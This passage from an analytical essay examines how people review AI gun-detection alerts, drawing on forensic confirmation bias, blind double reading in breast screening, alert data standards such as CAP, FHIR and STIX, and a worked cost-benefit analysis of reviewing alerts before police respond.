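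The inspector general blamed the unusual similarity of the prints and circular reasoning. Once the first examiner had found some real similarities, he began to see others in the blurred print because they were present in Mayfield's. The laboratory's confidence in its own examiners then kept it from taking the Spanish result seriously enough. Since making the match, the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. One admitted that they might have been more sceptical of the match if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing machine adverts.

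The inspector general did not find enough evidence that the verifier in the Mayfield case had copied the earlier verdict. The verifier declined an interview and had left no notes, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. Moses made the same mistake although he had no FBI colleagues to please. But Moses's task was to review the FBI's identification, so his mistake doesn't show that an examiner who didn't know the FBI's verdict would have made it too.

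The evidence about the unit chief is better. He said that his high regard for the other two examiners had biased his review. He also said that since taking the job in 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* carried an FBI statement stressing that the inquiry had found no misconduct. That finding reflects poorly on the laboratory's rules, because the examiners made all these mistakes without breaking a rule.

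### What changes when the second reviewer can't see the verdict

Fingerprint examiners can change their minds about the same prints when they are given irrelevant information. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgements after being led to believe that a suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. A respected colleague's verdict could plausibly have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't test that.

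*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a study of firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. But the study used real cases, in which nobody knew the true answers, so some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes by the second examiner.

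Scurich and Albright call informed checks "worse than ineffective" if they give the impression that several people reached the same conclusion independently. That seems right when the recipient doesn't know how the check worked. But an informed check can still catch a careless error, and it does little harm if a label shows that the second person knew the first verdict.

Disagreement is rare in ordinary firearms work. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, 72.4 percent of respondents said that verifiers "rarely" disagreed with them, and 22.4 percent said "never". Those answers could mean that examiners are very accurate or that verifiers tend to follow them.

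The largest comparison comes from breast cancer screening, where two people read each woman's mammograms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. For about a third of the women, the computer hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the two disagreed about recalling a woman for more tests, a third reader or a group decided.

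| For every 10,000 women | Decision hidden | Decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Readers disagreed | 357 | 337 |
| Women recalled | 396 | 416 |
| Cancers found | 88 | 86 |

Second readers seem to have copied some recalls. When the first reader chose to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed in about 75 percent of cases if they could see the first reader's decision and 70 percent if they couldn't. When the first reader chose no recall, the second recalled about 2.3 percent of women either way. Perhaps a decision not to recall has little influence because readers expect it for about 95 women in 100.

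When the second reader copies a recall, the two readers skip the discussion that a disagreement would have started, so more healthy women come back for tests. The difference in cancers found was small enough to be due to chance. First readers had no earlier decision to copy, but they still recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader couldn't see their decision. The study wasn't randomised, so some of the difference in recalls may come from the centres themselves.

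Cooper and colleagues also describe Dutch results, which show that the effect of hiding decisions depends heavily on what happens after a disagreement. In the Dutch study, every disagreement led to a recall. Screening detected 83 percent of cancers when decisions were hidden and 76 percent when they were visible, but hiding them also meant recalling more women (3.3 percent instead of 2.9 percent). In England, where someone settled the disagreements, hiding decisions was associated with fewer recalls. A station that hides verdicts therefore needs to decide beforehand who settles a disagreement about a gun.

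Even if a verdict is hidden, the next reviewer may be able to reveal it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that British systems let second readers unblind themselves, and that European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding.

### When the dismissal was the mistake

A wrong dismissal can do more harm if it also silences later alerts. Suppose a reviewer at the station mistakes a real gun for a tripod, and the software then mutes alerts about the man carrying it for ten minutes to avoid repeats. A second camera gets a much better view of the gun, but nobody gets an alert. Such failures are hard to study because a muted alert may leave no record.

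In the worked example, a dismissal left the odds of a weapon at about 1 to 2,200. If another camera then raised an equally strong and fully independent alert, the odds would rise to about 1 to 2.4, a 29 percent chance, which is far too high to ignore. If the second alert came from the same misleading shape, the odds would barely change. So a dismissal should apply to the evidence the reviewer examined, not to the person or the platform. An AI company that has decided not to refer a user to the police faces the same question when its software flags that user again.

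When FBI Laboratory examiners could neither identify nor exclude a suspect, they usually declared the print from the crime scene to be of "no value", so investigators never learned that the laboratory couldn't rule the suspect out. The inspector general recommended reporting such results as "inconclusive", partly because examiners who fear letting a terrorist go may otherwise feel pressure to declare a match. A person who reviews gun alerts with only two buttons to choose from may feel similar pressure.

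### Judging first and comparing afterwards

As a compromise, the second reviewer can record a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's. The software then shows both verdicts and the reasons for them. The reviewers can change their minds, but their original judgements stay on record. This keeps the second judgement independent and still uses what the first reviewer noticed.

Some forensic examiners object to hiding information because they think more context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes this argument and Bill Thompson's reply to it. His mathematical model shows that irrelevant information can increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads examiners to accept weaker matches. *Biased and Biasing* recommends hiding as much irrelevant information as possible, and notes that more than 40 percent of formal requests for forensic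 examination reveal whether the suspect has a criminal record.

Unlike a criminal record, an earlier verdict contains evidence about the picture. A second reviewer who takes it into account may well be right more often. But a dispatcher who hears both verdicts will probably count the first reviewer's evidence twice. Delaying the first verdict until the second reviewer has given their own avoids this without discarding it.

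The evidence for the compromise is indirect. In English breast screening with hidden decisions, two people judge separately and others then settle any disagreement. This is close to the compromise, but it doesn't show what happens when the same two readers compare their judgments. The inspector general recommended a similar order for a single examiner, who would record the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it closely with a suspect's. To save time, examiners could skip this step unless a quick look had turned up a promising candidate.

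The extra work created by hiding the last verdict depends on the task. In the English figures, hiding decisions was associated with about 20 more disagreements to settle and about 20 fewer recalls for every 10,000 women. A full second examination in a firearms case could take hours, since examiners most often said a typical case took two to four hours for bullets and one to two for cartridge cases. A gun alert takes seconds to review, and two people can look at it at the same time, so the station would need more staff but would lose little time.

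Sending the second reviewer only the 29 or so alerts, out of 1,009, that the first reviewer confirmed would save the station work, but it would also reveal the first verdict on every alert sent. The inspector general saw the same problem at the FBI and suggested mixing in decoy prints that don't match. If the station added 29 dismissed alerts, the second reviewer would see 58 in all and couldn't guess the first verdict just from receiving an alert. The second reviewer could also catch a wrong dismissal, though rarely, since the added alerts are only 3 percent of the 980 that the first reviewer dismissed.

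The officer on platform 2 has to decide what to do now, so they should still see the verdicts. If one reviewer has seen a tripod, the officer needs to know straight away, even if a second reviewer is still looking.

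## Records and rules that keep doubt attached to an alert

The station's software can show the officer on platform 2 both reviewers' verdicts only if it stores them in a form the police can read. Emergency services, hospitals and computer security teams already share data in formats that can hold some of this information, so a railway or a school district could reuse their fields.

### Public warnings

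The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is a format for warnings about dangers such as floods, fires and attacks. One CAP message can set off sirens, interrupt television programmes and reach phones. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), a technical standard from the industry body OASIS, also allows sensors to send messages automatically, which makes the format a good candidate for AI alerts.

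CAP has separate fields for urgency, severity and certainty, so a sender can mark a gun alert "immediate" and "extreme" without implying that the gun is probably real. The certainty field's five possible values only roughly fit the worked example of a million camera scans.

| Certainty | Official meaning | Case from the station |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | It has happened or is happening | An officer sees the gun |
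| Likely | More than about 50% | An alert with a score of 0.95 or above (80%) |
| Possible | About 50% or less | An alert that a reviewer confirmed (30%) |
| Unlikely | Close to 0% | An alert that a reviewer dismissed (0.05%) |
| Unknown | The sender doesn't know | An alert from a new, untried detector |

An unreviewed alert, with its 0.9 percent chance of being real, could be labelled either "possible" or "unlikely". If the sender chooses "possible", it gets the same label as a confirmed alert that is more than 30 times as likely to be real. The station could put the exact figure in one of CAP's spare fields, but other organisations' software might not display it. OASIS notes that some devices show only the headline, and suggests a length of about 160 characters. The headline itself therefore needs to state the doubt, and "Software alert, platform 2, nobody has checked it, about 1 in 110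 such alerts are real" fits easily within that length.

CAP also has a cancel message, which cancels the earlier messages listed in its "references" field. The standard makes that field optional, so a sender can produce a valid cancellation that doesn't identify what it cancels. Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for organisations that supply alert feeds, requires the reference. But it ranks cancelling last of three ways to end an alert, after letting it expire and sending an "all clear". Those alternatives suit a storm that has passed, but they would be misleading for an alert triggered by a bag of crisps, because "all clear" implies that there had been a danger.

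*Clarify and standardize ways to cancel a CAP alert*, an entry in the list of problems kept by CAP's maintainers at OASIS, describes several ways to cancel, "each with subtle meanings", and suggests barring cancellations from including the block of text that describes an event. But senders widely use that block to explain why they are cancelling, according to a message on an OASIS mailing list. The experiments on corrections support this practice, since an explanation such as "it's a tripod" works better than "cancelled" alone.

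The standard's example of a false alarm has a gap that people in Hawaii would recognise, because it doesn't include calling back people who have already answered the phone. After officials cancel the alert, automatic dialling systems stop making calls, road signs reset and broadcasters transmit the cancellation.

In another example, people receive one warning through several channels, and this "corroboration" makes them more likely to act. That is useful if a flood is coming, but two calls about the same footage could likewise convince a dispatcher that there were two witnesses. CAP has an optional field for grouping messages about the same incident, which would help the dispatcher spot the duplicate.

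### Diagnoses and test results

Hospitals exchange records in a format called FHIR, from the standards organisation HL7. HL7's *Resource Condition* defines the record for a diagnosis, including a field for how well established it is. The options are "unconfirmed", "provisional", "differential" (one of several candidates), "confirmed", "refuted" and "entered in error". The emergency doctor who wrote "gastritis" on the admission form could have chosen "differential", and the ward would have known that a heart attack was still possible.

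But the doctor could also have left the field blank, because the current release requires every record to state whether the condition is active but not whether it is confirmed. Software can therefore send "gastritis, active" to another hospital with no sign that the diagnosis was a guess. The field also has no place for a probability, and HL7 defines "confirmed" as having sufficient evidence without specifying how much is sufficient.

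The distinctions can also disappear when software converts one list of terms to another. HL7's draft *Mapping from Condition Verification Status to Canonical Status Codes for FHIR Resources* (2020) turns both "provisional" and "unconfirmed" into "unconfirmed", so a doctor's tentative diagnosis looks the same as one that lacks enough evidence to be asserted.

FHIR handles dismissals better than most formats. If doctors believed that a patient had an illness and later evidence disproved it, HL7 advises keeping the record, marking it "refuted" and attaching the evidence. The record's list of participants can include devices as well as people, so it can show that software raised the suspicion and a doctor rejected it.

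Test results have their own status labels, and "cancelled" is easy to misread. HL7's *Observation Status* defines a cancelled result as one that is unavailable because the measurement was never started or finished. A withdrawn result is labelled "entered in error", although according to a note it should be "cancelled" if people have already acted on it. If a radiologist rejects an AI alert for a brain bleed and the software marks it "cancelled", the stroke team could reasonably conclude that the scan was never finished. A "final" result can also be wrong, because the label means only that the result is complete.

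### Cyber threats and records of origin

Computer security teams use a format called STIX to warn each other about threats, such as an internet address that hackers have used. A warning's author can attach a confidence value, and other organisations can attach opinions. *Threat opinions* (2025), documentation from the software company ServiceNow, describes an opinion as a rating of how far someone agrees with another organisation's information, with an explanation.

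This is a good model for a reviewer's verdict because it keeps both the original warning and the objection on record. OASIS's *STIX2.1Proposal OpinionObject*, an early draft, offered "neutral" and "no opinion" as separate choices. Similar options at the station could distinguish a reviewer who studied the clip and couldn't decide from one who hadn't formed a view.

As ServiceNow points out, STIX doesn't explain how to interpret opinions, so a reader may count three people who relied on the same evidence as three independent checks. A single confidence value also can't separate likelihood from analytic confidence. The value can change when another system receives it. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Observed Data SDO* describes software that converts incoming confidence values to its own scale.

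The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard records where information came from. It links things (such as a clip), activities (such as a review) and the people or software responsible for them. A dispatcher's software could use these links to trace both calls about platform 2 back to camera 14. PROV can record that a reviewer examined the clip, but it has no standard field for how likely the clip is to show a gun or for the reviewer's verdict.

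| Format | Most useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | Certainty, cancellations, lists of recipients | "Possible" covers almost everything up to 50% |
| FHIR | Showing that someone refuted a claim, and why | No probability, and the status is optional |
| STIX | Reviewers who disagree with the original | One value for both likelihood and confidence |
| PROV | Tracing messages to the same source | No verdict or likelihood |

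There seem to be no published figures on how often people fill in these fields. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* includes tests of whether products can exchange confidence values and opinions, but a product can pass even if its users never enter any. Counting completed fields wouldn't show how often they hold useful information. For example, CAP requires a certainty value in every description of an event, but a sender can comply by choosing "unknown" each time.

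Staff may leave parts of an alert's record blank. Platforms that report child abuse material often leave blank the box that shows whether anyone has viewed the file. The station's software should therefore fill in whatever it can, such as the camera and the time, and display a missing verdict as "nobody has reviewed this".

### One record for the Kenwood alert

The table combines the useful parts of these formats in one record. It shows the alert at Kenwood High School at 7:06 p.m., just after district staff cancelled it. The alert number, the number of acknowledgements and the reviewers' exact words are invented.

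| Field | Content at 7:06 p.m. | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "DISMISSED at 7:06. Three reviewers saw no gun." | CAP |
| Alert number | 4471 | CAP |
| Origin | Gun-detection software, 7:04 p.m. | PROV |
| Evidence | Link to the footage | FHIR |
| Likelihood | Before district review: fewer than 1 in 100 alerts like this have needed police | None |
| Confidence | "One camera, object partly hidden by his hand" | STIX |
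| Verdicts | Omnilert's reviewer: forwarded. District and police reviewers: no gun | STIX |
| Independent evidence | None | None |
| Recipients | 15, of whom 9 have acknowledged the dismissal | CAP |

The likelihood comes from counting past alerts, and it applied before the three officials looked. If the school also displays a figure like the 90 percent alleged in the students' lawsuit, that figure should appear beside the count so that nobody mistakes it for the chance of a gun.

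The record describes what Omnilert's reviewer did instead of calling the alert "verified", because forwarding an alert is not the same as confirming it. It also keeps every earlier verdict, as laboratories keep a wrong result beside its correction. If another camera showed a gun at 7:10, the headline would change, but anyone could still see what the three reviewers had decided at 7:06 and on what evidence.

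The next table follows the alert through the evening. The third column assumes that the district and the police share the record, and that staff other than the reviewers see an alert only after a decision.

| Time | What people had | What the record would have shown them |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The reviewers and the principal receive the alert | Reviewers: "Nobody in the district has checked this." Principal: nothing yet |
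| 7:06 p.m. | A separate message cancels the alert | Reviewers and principal: "DISMISSED", above the picture |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal has the picture but hasn't noticed the cancellation | Principal: "DISMISSED at 7:06", on the same screen as the picture |
| 7:17 p.m. | The school resource officer has the principal's report and, the students allege, a screenshot | Officer: a link that opens the dismissal |
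| After 7:17 p.m. | The police precinct has a call from the resource officer | Dispatcher: "Alert 4471, dismissed, no new evidence" |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer has a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Officer: no call, or "Software alert, dismissed, please check" |

The record would have given the principal, the resource officer and the dispatcher each a chance to stop the response. Much of the information already existed. Matthews reports that Omnilert's notifications can include an alert's status, but at Kenwood the status was in one message and the picture in another.

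A record can't help if people don't use it. A frightened principal might phone the police and say only that a boy had a gun. The dispatcher could ask, "Did you see him yourself, or is this an alert? What's the number?" A caller who can't give a number might be an eyewitness, so the dispatcher shouldn't delay the call because of a blank field.

### Rules for using the record

Staff should send a link to the record instead of copying its contents, so that everyone who opens it sees the current status. People will still take screenshots, so the software could print the alert number, the time and "check status before acting" across every picture, much as Kent's colleagues printed their warning in red across the tables.

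Links depend on a working network, so people also need to know to treat an alert as unreviewed when its record won't open. This is safer than assuming a reviewer confirmed it, and they can still take a careful look. For officers on a radio, the dispatcher can read out the alert's status when sending them and check it again just before they arrive.

Only reviewers should receive an alert that nobody has reviewed. CAP already supports this with "private" messages, which go only to named addresses, and the instruction "assess", which means recipients should evaluate the information. Baltimore County Public Schools sends the same alerts to other staff "for awareness purposes", but it is hard for them to treat a picture of a boy who may have a gun as background information.

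This rule needs a time limit in case the reviewers are busy or asleep. If nobody opens the alert within 30 seconds, for example, the software could pass it to another reviewer. If nobody has decided after two minutes, it should send the alert to the dispatcher with a headline stating that no person has checked it.

A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, including people who heard about it by phone. Anyone who passes on an alert by phone should therefore add the recipient to the record, which could take a single tap. The software then prompts each recipient to acknowledge the cancellation, and a staff member calls those who don't, starting with anyone already on the way.

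An officer in a moving car should also repeat "dismissed, no gun" over the radio, because a misunderstanding there could be fatal.

Nobody should use force because of an alert alone. Before officers point guns at someone, handcuff them or arrest them, they should have either a current verdict confirming the alert or independent evidence, such as a passenger's account of seeing the weapon. A verdict is current if the reviewer has seen the latest evidence. Detroit's settlement and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act set similar conditions for face matches.

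The Lawyers' Committee proposes that an AI alert alone should not justify even a stop or a search. It also proposes that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. An officer who hears that the alert came from software and nobody has seen a gun knows to look at the boy's hands before giving orders.

Someone who disagrees with a dismissal needs a quick way to reopen it. A principal who has only the picture the reviewers saw can ask them to look again. A principal who can see the boy through a window has new evidence and should call the police at once, then add that evidence to the record.

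### What two minutes cost

Reviewing alerts before anyone responds saves needless police trips, but it delays the response to real weapons and misses some of them. In the worked example, a million scans produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If the police respond to all of them, they make about 1,000 needless trips. A reviewer cuts these to 20. But if the review takes two minutes, as it did at Kenwood, the police reach real weapons two minutes later. The reviewer also wrongly dismisses about one real weapon in twenty.

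Over those million scans, review therefore does less harm than responding to everything if

*980 × harm of a needless response > 8.55 × harm of a two-minute delay + 0.45 × harm of a missed weapon*

The answer depends on how bad the delay is. If the delay does no harm, the inequality holds as long as a missed weapon is less than about 2,180 times as bad as a needless response (980 ÷ 0.45).

| How bad a two-minute delay is | Review does less harm if a missed weapon is less than |
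|---|---|
| It does no harm | 2,180 times as bad as a needless response |
| A tenth as bad as missing the weapon | 750 times as bad |
| As bad as missing the weapon | 109 times as bad |

A missed gun could lead to several deaths, while most needless responses frighten people but injure no one. Someone could therefore reasonably think that one missed gun is worse than 2,180 needless responses. On those figures, that judgment would mean the police should respond to every alert.

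The calculation leaves out two points in favour of review. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses an alert, a teacher or a passenger may still notice the gun. Police who had answered hundreds of false alarms would also probably hurry less, so some of the nine immediate responses would be slower.

Review also costs money. Omnilert's monitoring service cost Baltimore County $560,000 a year, or about $5.09 per student, according to Matthews. That doesn't include the time of the district's own reviewers.

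### Responding faster to the strongest alerts

Of the station's 1,009 past alerts, the five with scores of 0.95 or above included four real weapons. The police could respond to such alerts at once and let reviewers check the rest first. If the reviewers are just as accurate on the remaining 1,004 alerts, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Needless responses | Real weapons, immediate response | Real weapons, two minutes later | Real weapons wrongly dismissed |
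|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to everything | 1,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Review everything first | 20 | 0 | 8.55 | 0.45 |
| Respond at once to scores of 0.95 or above | 21 | 4 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

For one extra needless response, the police reach four real weapons without delay, and wrong dismissals fall by almost half.

The table is probably too optimistic. Five alerts are too few to show that 80 percent of such alerts are real, and lower scores may come from blurrier clips that reviewers find harder to judge. None of these policies would catch the tenth weapon in the million scans, because the software doesn't detect it.

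Another way to save time is to send police while reviewers check the alert, so that the review doesn't delay the response to a true alert. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If police had set off when the software first raised the alert and taken just as long, they would have heard the verdict about four minutes before arriving.

But this means sending a car to every alert and turning most of the cars round. Those cars are unavailable for other emergencies, and driving fast is dangerous. The cancellation must also be reliable, since armed officers who don't get it will arrive looking for a gunman. Setting off early makes most sense when alerts are few or a car is already close.

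### When to act without waiting

People who have their own evidence of danger, such as hearing shots or seeing a gun, should act at once rather than open an app to check whether a reviewer agrees. They should do the same when the software has raised no alert, because the lack of an alert doesn't mean that a building is safe. In the lawsuit over the shooting at Antioch High School, the injured student alleges that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit what its software can detect.

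Immediate action also makes sense when it does little harm if the alert is false. The station could hold a train for two minutes or ask nearby staff to keep passengers away from one end of the platform. A school could keep pupils inside. These steps protect people while the reviewer checks the alert, and they don't require an armed response.

Short delays add up when alerts are common, though. Holding a train for each of the station's 1,009 alerts would delay passengers by a total of nearly 34 hours, not counting delays to the trains behind. Staff might soon start ignoring the instruction.

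In hospitals, waiting for a perfect answer can be as dangerous as acting on a wrong one. The doctor with the doubtful potassium result doesn't wait for a second blood sample if the heart tracing already looks abnormal. The tracing is fast, doesn't depend on the laboratory's measurement and is directly related to the danger. Officers need a similar check for gun alerts, such as a second camera or a phone call to someone on the platform.

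### How well tested these measures are

The evidence for these measures varies widely. In the table, "tested" means someone has reported results from real AI alerts, and "borrowed" means the evidence comes from another field.

| Measure | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews alerts before police respond | Tested | Omnilert's reviewers removed 96% of detections, but there are no figures for real guns they dismissed |
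| Officers check the evidence themselves before stopping anyone | Tested for number plates | None of Roseville's 1,011 misread plates led to a stop |
| A number beside the probability word | Borrowed | Readers of intelligence reports understood the words better |
| Fixed headings for each handoff | Borrowed | Medical errors fell after hospitals adopted I-PASS |
| One person responsible for each alert | Borrowed | Missed follow-up was more common when two clinicians got the same alert |
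| The receiver repeats the cancellation | Borrowed | Read-back caught errors in laboratory phone calls |
| The cancellation explains what the object was | Borrowed | Readers of invented stories relied less on the false claim |
| The second reviewer decides before seeing the first verdict | Borrowed | Results from breast cancer screening |
| A link to one live status | Untested | None |
| Cancellations that follow an alert through phone calls | Untested | None |
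| No force without a current verdict or independent evidence | Untested for guns | Detroit has a similar rule for face matches but no published results |

Even the "tested" measures lack a comparison with similar places that didn't use them. For instance, Roseville's officers might have noticed the wrong plates without a fixed routine, although that seems unlikely for all 1,011.

The two measures that would have helped most directly at Kenwood are both untested. The live link would be easy to try. During a drill, the station could raise a practice alert and dismiss it two minutes later. Half the staff would get a link to the record, and the other half would get a copied picture followed by a separate cancellation. The station could then count how many people in each group tried to report a gun. CAP has an "exercise" label for such messages, but after the false alarm in Hawaii, it would be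 wise to route the drill's calls to a colleague instead of the police.
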